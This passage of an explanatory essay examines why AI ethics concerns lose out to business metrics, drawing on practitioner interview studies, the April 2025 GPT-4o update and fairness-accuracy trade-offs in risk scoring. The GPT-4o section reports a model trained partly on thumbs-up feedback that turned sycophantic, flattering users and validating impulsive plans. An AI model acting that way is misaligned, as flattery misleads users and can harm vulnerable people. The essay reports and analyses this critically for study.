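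Even a team with good test results may not know how to act on them, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the *results-actionability gap*. Suppose a company chatbot gives an employee the wrong holiday allowance. The fault could lie in the developers' instructions, the search component that fetched the wrong document, or the language model itself. The developers can't tell which to fix from a test that only marks the answer as wrong. The same is true of a biased answer. Some practitioners therefore choose metrics for things they know how to improve, which is sensible but could leave a serious harm unmeasured because it has no obvious remedy.

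Some practitioners choose a metric because it is easy to explain. A data scientist working on content moderation picked the F1 score as "the easiest way to have one number", which colleagues could follow without knowing how it worked. F1 gives equal weight to wrongly removing a harmless post and missing an abusive one, though users might consider one error worse than the other.

Ten of the 19 practitioners also said they had to argue for evaluation inside their organisations, so some apparent resistance to ethics may be a general reluctance to spend time on testing. More time for testing would sometimes improve both performance and ethics. A developer of software that transcribes medical consultations pointed out that one wrong word can negate an entire clinical report, so checking the software's performance also helps protect patients.

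### Is there a gap between principle and practice?

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue that people work out what an ethical principle requires while they are building something, and that different professions notice different problems. They conclude that it is often wrong to describe practitioners as having principles and failing to apply them, as most of this research does. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they interviewed 14 people involved in using AI against human trafficking, from law enforcement, companies, research and organisations that support survivors. Everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, so indifference is unlikely to explain their disagreements.

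Interviewees disagreed about privacy. One interviewee's organisation runs a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. Its designers assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so it has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. Another interviewee, who searches the dark web for evidence of trafficking, wanted to collect and combine as much data as possible, and thought that protecting data at all costs hinders the cause. Both could sincerely agree that AI should respect privacy and protect the vulnerable. A third, who also worked with law enforcement, accepted linking personal data but not using it to identify individuals, even though this limited what investigators could do.

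Decisions that look technical can involve the same disagreement. The developers of a screening tool for workers considered collecting photographs to tell apart people with similar names. Frontline staff were in favour, but the developers decided that photographs carried too much risk for the workers. Leaving them out may have made the records less reliable. Some concerns never come up for a decision. When the researchers asked one investigator whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling, they got little response.

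Do-Ngoc and Carmel are persuasive about cases like these, and they usefully warn against treating every departure from a principle as negligence. But some of their interviews fit the older description quite well, because the people knew what they wanted to do and lacked the means or the permission. One researcher believed that a tool for detecting forced labour required long involvement with the people who would use it or be affected by it. The fellowship that paid for the work provided neither the resources nor the connections for that, and the prototype remained unfinished. An interviewee who sells supply-chain software wanted to do some good but said, "we still need to drive revenue first".

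Other practitioners left ethical questions to someone else. A technology developer said ethics is the responsibility of whoever applies a technology, a view similar to that of the engineer who made the OneNote comparison. The dark-web investigator left the final judgement to the courts, but a court sees a case only after developers have decided which data to collect and whom to flag.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them and did not interview survivors or workers, so we don't know which of these designs the people affected would have chosen. Still, the interviews suggest that different problems need different remedies. More money and time might have allowed the researcher to finish the forced-labour tool, but would not have settled the argument between the chatbot's designers and the investigator over how much privacy to give up to find victims.

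## Why do metrics usually prevail over ethical concerns inside companies?

Practitioners often say they lack the time and staff for ethical work, but their companies decide how to allocate both. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews to examine how companies make these decisions. Most interviewees were current or former AI ethics workers at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning and had no ethics duties.

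The ethics workers rarely met open hostility. Most engineers and product managers were agreeable, and one interviewee remembered colleagues telling her they were happy to help. Her recommendations still often came to nothing. Put together, the interviews describe a chain of events that can defeat an ethical concern even when nobody opposes it:

1. Leaders choose a North Star metric, such as monthly users or revenue, and give each team a smaller target that contributes to it.
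2. Managers judge teams by these targets, and staff win promotions by meeting them.
3. Someone proposes a safeguard that would lower the metric. Managers ask for numerical proof that the harm is real and large enough to justify the loss.
4. The company has not collected the data that such proof would need.
5. Nobody can supply the proof, so the product goes ahead unchanged.

An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked at a company that made its money from engagement, the time and attention people give a product. His team studied whether to add friction, which makes a product slightly slower or harder to use in order to prevent harm. To persuade managers, the team needed evidence tying the platform to real-world harm, strong enough that the company would expect to lose more money without the friction than with it. James never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

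### The unequal burden of proof

James's team had to prove both that the platform hurt people and that the harm would cost the company more than preventing it, while nobody had to prove that the existing product was harmless. If the harm had fallen entirely on users, the team could not have met the cost requirement, however well they documented it.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $1 million in revenue and would prevent $20 million of harm to users if the suspected harm is real. The safeguard is worth having whenever the chance that the harm is real exceeds 5%. A company that wants to be 95% sure before it acts would reject the safeguard even at 90%. By Rudner's reasoning, a company that insists on proof has in effect decided that wrongly adding a safeguard is much worse than wrongly leaving one out.

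Product managers can fairly object that if they accepted every safeguard with a 5% chance of being needed, about 19 in 20 would turn out to be unnecessary and would make the product slow and annoying for no benefit. This is a reason to weigh a safeguard's likely benefits against its likely drawbacks, but it doesn't justify treating an unproven harm as zero.

The usual tests also detect gains more easily than harms. An A/B test with 10,000 users in each group will usually detect a rise from 50% to 52% in the share who come back the next day. Suppose the new version also raises the number of users who have a serious problem with the product from 7 in 10,000 to 10 or 11. The test would probably miss this increase even if the company were counting such problems, because a difference of three or four people could easily be due to chance. Some harms also take months to develop, while a test may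 last only days.

### Late reviews, pass marks and reorganisations

Timing makes proof even harder. Ethics workers had good experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, because changing direction was still easy. More often, teams consulted them after training a model and shortly before release. Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided whether there was time for anything else. One former employee of a large company said teams were open to her suggestions but would answer, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

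Some teams never consulted their company's fairness team. A director at another large company told the interviewer he had not needed to, because every launch had its own review and metrics. Academics had repeatedly criticised algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias, which a launch review would miss if none of its metrics measured it.

Engineers who did agree to run a fairness test often wanted to know what score they had to reach. One ethics worker remembered them asking, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The request is reasonable, because a threshold tells engineers when the job is finished. But setting one means deciding how much worse a product may work for some people than for others, and the ethics workers had no law or agreed standard on which to base that decision. Without a threshold, a team cannot fail a fairness test the way it can miss a revenue target.

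Frequent reorganisations caused further trouble. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects earlier colleagues had already tried. A reorganisation probably hurts an ethics worker more than a product manager, because a product manager's authority comes with the job, while an ethics worker depends on personal relationships that may have taken months to build. Some co-workers may not know that ethics workers exist. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

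Speaking up could also damage a career. One interviewee had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to have to stop a launch at the last moment, without the seniority or protection to do it. Several interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

Ali and colleagues heard mainly from one side of these disputes. A product manager might remember the same events as sensible decisions about weak evidence. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and we can't tell whether their stories would have been better or worse. A few interviewees described a more formal process, which they mostly liked, in which every product gets an impact assessment at the start and a committee must approve sensitive ones.

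### What gives an ethics team influence?

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines more closely what happens once a company has such procedures. It draws on interviews, held between February and July 2023, with 26 people who did ethics work at eight technology companies. Some of these companies required ethics reviews for every release, and named people had to approve each stage.

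Even at companies with clear guidelines and release procedures, the team that owned the product usually had the last word. An applied scientist at one such company joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

Ahlawat and colleagues distinguish between measuring a problem and fixing it. Ethics teams could measure fairly freely, because measurement doesn't interfere with anyone's plans. A fix may remove a feature or delay a launch, so the ethics team has to negotiate for it, with little to bargain with. One team got a fairness metric built into its company's A/B testing platform, so that engineers saw it beside the business figures. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," one interviewee said.

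Three arguments persuaded product teams: that the law required a change, that it would improve the product, and that the company was in the middle of a public scandal. Legal advice was the most effective. According to one interviewee, a single lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can override any number of unhappy executives. But a concern that fits none of these arguments has little chance of being addressed. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there is no legal risk and fairness would seriously hurt the product's results, there is "virtually no way" to get the work done.

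The argument that addressing an ethical problem improves product quality is strongest when the problem affects many users, so work on problems that affect small groups is hard to justify. An engineer who wanted to improve local civic content on a social media platform met resistance because such a "little sliver of content" would not change the product team's main metrics. Success is also hard to demonstrate, because a harm that a safeguard prevents doesn't appear in any record. The ethics team therefore has little to show when the company next looks for savings.

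Most of these interviewees were ethics specialists, who might be expected to feel ignored. Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, interviewed the engineers themselves, in start-ups, large technology companies, finance and university research. The engineers knew about the harms and often had safeguards in mind but could not act, which the researchers call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". One engineer thought that all of the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised". Most of the five barriers named in the study resemble something the ethics specialists had described.

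| Barrier | What it means | What ethics specialists reported |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility fragmentation | Engineers work on one component, far from the people it affects | Product teams treated ethics as somebody else's problem |
| Compliance displacement | Tools and checkboxes replace judgement | Legal compliance took over time meant for explainability and user control |
| Incentive misalignment | Leaders reward speed more than rigour | Promotions depended on metrics and launches |
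| Financial displacement | Commercial pressure wears down ethical motivation | Product teams stopped cooperating when money became tight |
| Institutional skill mismatch | Companies ask engineers for ethical judgements they have no training to make | Engineers asked for a pass mark |

Two groups with different interests therefore give similar accounts, which makes both more believable. But engineers have a motive to blame their employers instead of themselves. Vlasceanu and colleagues conclude that more ethics training will not solve the problem. Their fifth barrier, a lack of training in making ethical judgements, partly contradicts this, since more training would presumably help. The researchers plan a larger survey to test their findings, according to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026).

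### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Interviews with anonymous staff rarely let outsiders follow one decision from beginning to end. But an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, is unusually well documented. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published an account of its mistake within days, and reporters later interviewed many of the people involved.

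OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. Engineers first train an existing model on examples of ideal answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, several *reward signals* rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals reflect factors such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

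Adding a signal reduces the influence of the others. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two, a main signal and the thumbs signal, and that the thumbs signal has weight $w$:

$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, and the model could answer honestly or flatter the user. With invented ratings, the totals might be as follows.

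| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if $w = 0.1$ | Total if $w = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The training would favour honesty at the lower weight and flattery at the higher one, switching when $w$ passes 2/7, or about 29%. OpenAI believes something similar happened when its combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

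Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, writes that people probably press thumbs-down out of frustration, but it is less clear who regularly presses thumbs-up. He also relays researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy may arise when the person who rates an answer is the one who asked the question. For example, someone who has just described their own business plan is not a neutral judge of the reply.

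OpenAI then put the update through several kinds of checks. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also had tests for false statements and deception, but had used them more to track progress than to block releases. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process did not include a test for it.

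Engineers had made many versions of the update, which OpenAI then A/B tested on a small number of users. By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, report Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The version that stood out in the tests, known internally as HH, gave answers that users preferred, and those users were more likely to come back the next day.

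Experienced staff also gave the model an informal vibe check. According to OpenAI, some testers thought the model seemed "slightly" off and worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy in these tests. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. If the employees are right, managers had a specific warning about behaviour that the company's own rules discouraged.

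On either account, managers had to weigh favourable metrics against an unquantified concern, and they launched the model because users in the test had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once, and one showed the chatbot saying that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

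The company called the launch "the wrong call". Its offline evaluations had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and the A/B tests had not measured it in enough detail. The company concluded that the testers had noticed something its metrics did not show and that it should have listened to them more closely.

The case is quite close to the chain that Ali and colleagues describe, but OpenAI could have collected the missing data. Anthropic, a rival developer, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was already researching related problems but hadn't made that research part of its launch approval process.

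OpenAI followed the same pattern when it chose a replacement for HH. It went back to a version from late March called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died, and some families sued. Most of these cases cannot be blamed on HH, which was available for only a few days, and a crisis during a conversation may have had other causes. At the time, though, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress, so it had no count of such cases to compare with the return rates. It later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania,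 a rate so low that even a large increase would be hard to detect in a small A/B test.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat false statements, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even based on testers' impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

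The first results came with the next major model in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new default model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early tests on real users, sycophantic answers became less common by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

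These are large improvements, but we should expect a model trained to lower a sycophancy score to do well on a sycophancy test. The figures from real users are more convincing, though OpenAI called them preliminary. A Stanford psychiatrist who compared the two models also told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems, but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

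In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. By August 2026, it was publishing safety evaluations, including some on mental health, for a routine ChatGPT update. The company now measures much more than it did and publishes more about its smaller releases. But the results only describe the models, and do not show whether testers' doubts have since stopped a launch despite good metrics. OpenAI's most important promise was that such doubts could do so.

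Meanwhile, OpenAI kept setting usage goals. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman announced a "code red" in response to competition, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

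### Are incentives the whole explanation?

Ali and colleagues and Vlasceanu and colleagues both favour incentives as the explanation. The best evidence for this is probably in the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, where ethics teams became much more influential when a lawyer saw a legal risk or a scandal reached the newspapers. The teams had the same knowledge and values as before, but ignoring them had become riskier for the company.

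Competition may strengthen the incentives. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and concludes that ethical oversight can keep its formal place in a company while losing influence as rivals speed up. The conclusion is plausible, but the study's method doesn't support it well. Frimpong relied on public documents, and all four companies face strong competition, so he couldn't compare them with a company that faces less. OpenAI's "Code Orange" is more direct evidence that a company under pressure turns to its usage figures.

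Still, not everyone at OpenAI was necessarily trying to keep people talking. Lambert disagrees with the many respected people in AI who believed the company had made the model flattering on purpose. He says that the people who train chatbot behaviour at the leading laboratories are not thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the product team was thinking about it. Both can be true, because the people who train a model and the people who choose which version to release may have different goals.

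Lack of knowledge explains some other cases better. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), a study of people who build human-like AI, found that many struggled to explain the ethical issues their work might raise. One said the team were machine learning people, not specialists in how humans use computers, and others left ethics to the product team. The study contrasts this with structural engineering, where licences and binding standards make safety part of everyone's job. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the GPT-4o launch, since OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic.

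Incentives can also produce ignorance. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), another study of practitioners, suggests that people adapt their thinking to workplaces that equate productivity with success. Someone rewarded for speed for ten years may no longer notice what they are skipping. That does not necessarily excuse them, because if a company's structure explained everything its staff did, nobody there would be responsible for anything. *Excuses, excuses*, an article on the professional identity of AI developers, argues that it is morally unjustifiable for developers to be marginal as moral agents when they are central to the business of AI.

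Sometimes people disagree about what is right. In 2020, OpenAI's staff debated whether to let Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, use the company's technology. Some thought it too risky for vulnerable people, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they want. GPT-4o divided people similarly. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, brought it back because so many users complained, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*. The Decoder reported that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against the retirement. Altman said that some users "really love" the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want. A manager who lets people keep a chatbot they are fond of may be respecting their autonomy as well as protecting a metric.

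Some ethics workers don't want to make the final decision. Many whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their job as providing information. One was frustrated that product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but thought product managers should decide because a model must also be useful and affordable.

Companies also have a respectable reason to prefer numbers to impressions. They adopted A/B tests partly so that decisions would not depend on whoever was most senior or persuasive. Lambert points out that models often seem odd, and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. At OpenAI, a few employees were uneasy, but many signals were favourable.

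Testers' unease can justify delaying an update even if it is usually mistaken. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about three quarters of the flawed updates and one quarter of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would raise doubts about 75 flawed ones and 225 sound ones, so their doubts would be mistaken three times out of four. But a 25% chance of a serious flaw is still a good reason to delay an update for a week and investigate, though not to cancel it. OpenAI described its choice as launching the update or withholding it, but it could also have waited until somebody had written a test for sycophancy.

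Respect for data can therefore be compatible with commercial incentives. A manager may follow the evidence honestly and still favour the company's interests every time, if the company has paid to measure how often people return but not what happens to them.

### What if an ethical aim became a company metric?

Metrics could also work in favour of ethics. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave was told early on that if he could ever get the chief executive to make fairness or ethics one of the North Star metrics, it "would have just changed everything". Teams would then have a reason to consult him early, since a poor result would count against them at the end of the quarter. The burden of proof would shift to any product manager who wanted to launch despite a fall in the ethical metric.

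A few of the ethics teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews agreed on shared targets with product teams, which helped them get regular cooperation. OpenAI's use of a sycophancy score in training goes further, because the score influences the model itself even if a busy manager doesn't notice it.

Such a metric would need to have consequences, as the team with the unused fairness figure discovered, and to reveal harm to small groups. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 38% of its chatbot's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these subjects as exceptions. The average over all conversations would be much lower, although flattery may do the most damage when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner.

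Choosing the wrong ethical metric could also repeat the original mistake. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes the company's first plan after the rollback, which was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This measure should detect flattery that users enjoy at first and later regret, but many of the people who petitioned to keep GPT-4o had been satisfied with it for a long time. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more, and the company could not determine which from a satisfaction score.

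## Do fairness and safety reduce a system's performance?

Product teams often worry that fairness work will make their models worse, and a short mathematical argument seems to support them. Let $H$ be all the models a team could build and $P(h)$ the performance of model $h$. A fairness or safety rule excludes some of these models and leaves a smaller set, $F$. The best model in the smaller set cannot beat the best model in the larger one:

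$$\max_{h \in F} P(h) \le \max_{h \in H} P(h)$$

In the same way, the fastest route to work that avoids toll roads can't be faster than the fastest route overall, though the two may be the same.

The inequality always holds, but a team can apply it to its own product only under three assumptions:

1. The labels are right. If they are wrong, a model can score worse while making better decisions. Suppose supervisors have underrated 20 of 100 capable women. A hiring model that recommends all 100 will appear to have made 20 mistakes. The hospital tool that used spending as its label had a fault of this kind.
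2. The original model was already the best available. A commuter who has always taken a slow road may find a route that is both faster and free of tolls.
3. The team measures performance the same way before and after. In the earlier example of two unequal groups of users, Model C won on a plain average, but Model D won when each group had equal weight.

Even if all three assumptions hold, the loss may be large, small or zero, so researchers have to measure it.

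### How large is the loss?

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) gave a well-known estimate of a substantial loss. They used records on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS, and trained their own model to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They then assumed that courts would detain 30% of defendants and looked for the rule that would prevent the most violent crime.

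Without a fairness constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone above a single risk threshold. Each of the three fairness constraints tested required different thresholds for Black and white defendants. In the table, "low-risk" detainees are those whose risk falls below the single threshold.

| Constraint | What must be equal across races | Low-risk share of detainees | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
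|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of defendants detained | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Share detained among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also has drawbacks, since it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Its defenders can say that it holds everybody to the same standard. The estimates treat an arrest as proof of a crime. If the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same behaviour, the labels are partly wrong and the constraints do less harm than estimated.

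Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found much smaller losses. They studied four programmes without enough resources to help everyone who needed it. A county in Kansas could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of going to jail. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out, and the city of San Jose had too few inspectors to check all its apartment buildings each year. The fourth was a hypothetical scheme, based on public data, to help 1,000 teachers' crowdfunding requests.

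Being selected is a benefit in these programmes, so the researchers measured fairness by *recall*, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches. With the original models, recall in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap in the student programme was as high as 250%. The researchers gave each group its own cutoff, chosen to make recall equal, and tested the cutoffs on data from a later period. Recall became much more equal, and *precision*, the share of selected cases that were in need, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

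None of these changes in precision was statistically significant. But a study with few test periods can miss a real loss, so the small size of the changes is better evidence than the lack of significance.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they report the loss in performance differently. Suppose courts detain 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of the 700 they release commit a violent crime. A 9% rise in that number means about 6 more offenders among those released and 6 fewer among the 300 detained, so precision falls by about 2 percentage points. That is more than Rodolfa and colleagues found, but not vastly more. Whether the loss is negligible depends on how much harm the mistakes cause. Six more violent crimes are serious, while giving 2% of the places in a tutoring scheme to students who would have stayed in school anyway is a minor waste.

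The loss in performance also depends on how much fairness a team demands. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports that in tests on four standard datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records, accuracy stayed fairly stable under mild pressure towards fairness and fell visibly under strong pressure. This makes sense because the first people to change places are those just above and just below the cutoff, whose scores are nearly the same, while later swaps involve people with very different scores.

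### Why can't every fairness measure be satisfied?

Rodolfa and colleagues could aim for equal recall because they had settled on one measure of fairness. In the dispute over COMPAS, the two sides used different measures. ProPublica correctly pointed out that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, while Northpointe, the company behind the tool, correctly replied that the people COMPAS flagged were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

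Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why. Let $p$ be a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who are true cases. Let $PPV$ be the share of flagged people who are true cases, and $FNR$ the share of true cases that the model misses. The false positive rate then follows:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 80% of the people a model flags are true cases, and the model misses 20% of true cases.

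| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The model raises one false alarm for every four true cases it finds, so Group 1, which has more true cases, also has more false alarms. Those false alarms are spread over fewer people, because Group 1 has fewer members who are not true cases. Such a person is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in Group 1 as in the other group, although the model is equally reliable for both groups on the other two measures. To bring Group 1's false alarm rate down to 5% while keeping 80% of flags correct, the model could wrongly flag only 25 people. It would then find only 100 of the 500 true cases.

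Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- A score means the same thing in each group, so 30% of the people with a score of 30% are true cases.
- True cases have the same average score in each group.
- People who are not true cases have the same average score in each group.

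No method, human or automated, can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

This is a conflict between kinds of fairness, and better performance can reduce it. If 95% of flags were correct in both groups and the model still missed 20% of true cases, the false positive rates would be about 4% and 1%. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to about 3, though an innocent member of Group 1 would still be four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in Group 2.

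Fairness measures are also easier to satisfy together when base rates are similar and small differences between groups are allowed. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) reports experiments on five datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several supposedly incompatible measures. The formula suggests how this is possible. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If 80% of flags were correct and 20% of true cases were missed in both groups, the false positive rates would be 20.8% and 12.8%. If instead 82.5% of flags were correct for Black defendants and 77.5% for white defendants, the false positive rates would be 17.7% and 14.8%. Allowing a 5-point difference in the share of correct flags would therefore reduce the gap in false positive rates from 8 points to about 3. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same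 adjustment would still leave a gap of about 11 points.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

A developer may be able to improve fairness without losing accuracy by picking a different model. Two lending models might each be wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, but not the same 100. If 80 of the first model's mistakes are unfair refusals of women, and the second model's mistakes fall evenly on women and men, a lender has a reason to prefer the second even though both are equally accurate. The existence of many equally accurate models that make different mistakes is called *model multiplicity*. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) attributes it to design choices, noisy data and the randomness in training, among other causes.

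Multiplicity matters in American discrimination law because of *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a policy can be illegal if it harms one group more than another without good reason, even unintentionally. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes three steps in such a case. A rejected loan applicant shows that approval rates differ between groups. The lender answers that its model serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can then win by producing a *less discriminatory alternative*, which would meet that need equally well with a smaller disparity.

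*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such an alternative almost always exists, and that developers should therefore have to make a reasonable search for one. Laufer and colleagues tested this claim mathematically. They scored a model by the share of true cases it selects minus the share of other people it selects, with an adjustable weight on the second share. With equal weights, the model for Groups 1 and 2 scores 80% minus 10.8%, or 69.2%.

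A perfect model would select exactly the 500 true cases in Group 1 and the 200 in Group 2. It would score 100%, but its selection rates would differ by 30 percentage points. The way to equalize the rates with the smallest loss in score is to select 300 more people in Group 2, all of them mistakes, which lowers the score to 76.9%. Laufer and colleagues proved that any model scoring 76.9% or less has an alternative that scores at least as high and selects both groups at the same rate. The original model scores 69.2%, so a company cannot defend it by saying that accuracy and equal selection rates conflict in principle.

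The proof assumes that whoever designs the alternative knows the true outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee that a developer can find such a model. Laufer and colleagues therefore also tested a simple search. Using a standard dataset called Adult, they retrained one type of model up to 100 times on random samples of the same training data and kept the version with the smallest disparity on separate data. On average, this reduced disparity on new data without making the model less useful. They also proved that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, but that a company with full information can efficiently find one that comes close.

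Searching for a fairer model is not always enough. In Kansas, Rodolfa and colleagues trained a wide range of models, and every one had a significant racial disparity until they adjusted the cutoffs. Multiplicity also creates another fairness problem. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that when equally accurate medical models disagree about a patient, that patient's prediction is arbitrary. Combining several models and withholding a prediction when they disagree reduced this problem and improved accuracy.

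The legal pressure to search has weakened in lending. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law.

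### When better data improve both

Many systems in use are far from the best available, so their fairness and accuracy can improve together. American property tax is one example. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and owners pay tax in proportion to that estimate. If two houses of similar size and age are worth $100,000 and $500,000, an assessor who knows only their size and age may value both at $300,000. At a tax rate of 1%, each owner pays $3,000, which is 3% of the cheaper home's value and 0.6% of the more expensive one's. Information about location would make the assessments more accurate and the tax fairer.

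Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, tested this with 26 million property sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 95% of US counties. They first compared models that used three characteristics of each property with models that used every available characteristic. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then added public Census data about neighbourhoods, such as income and education but not race, to existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

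These results are impressive, though most counties saw no significant change in both measures. Accuracy also supports fairness here, because a perfectly accurate assessment produces a perfectly proportional tax. In bail decisions, by contrast, even perfect predictions would lead to different detention rates for groups with different base rates.

More accurate assessments can still make property tax less fair if accuracy improves mainly for the rich. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but they mostly lower taxes for owners of expensive homes. Smith and colleagues therefore don't claim that accuracy and fairness always improve together, and they expect more conflict between the two where assessors already use excellent models.

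### The alignment tax on language models

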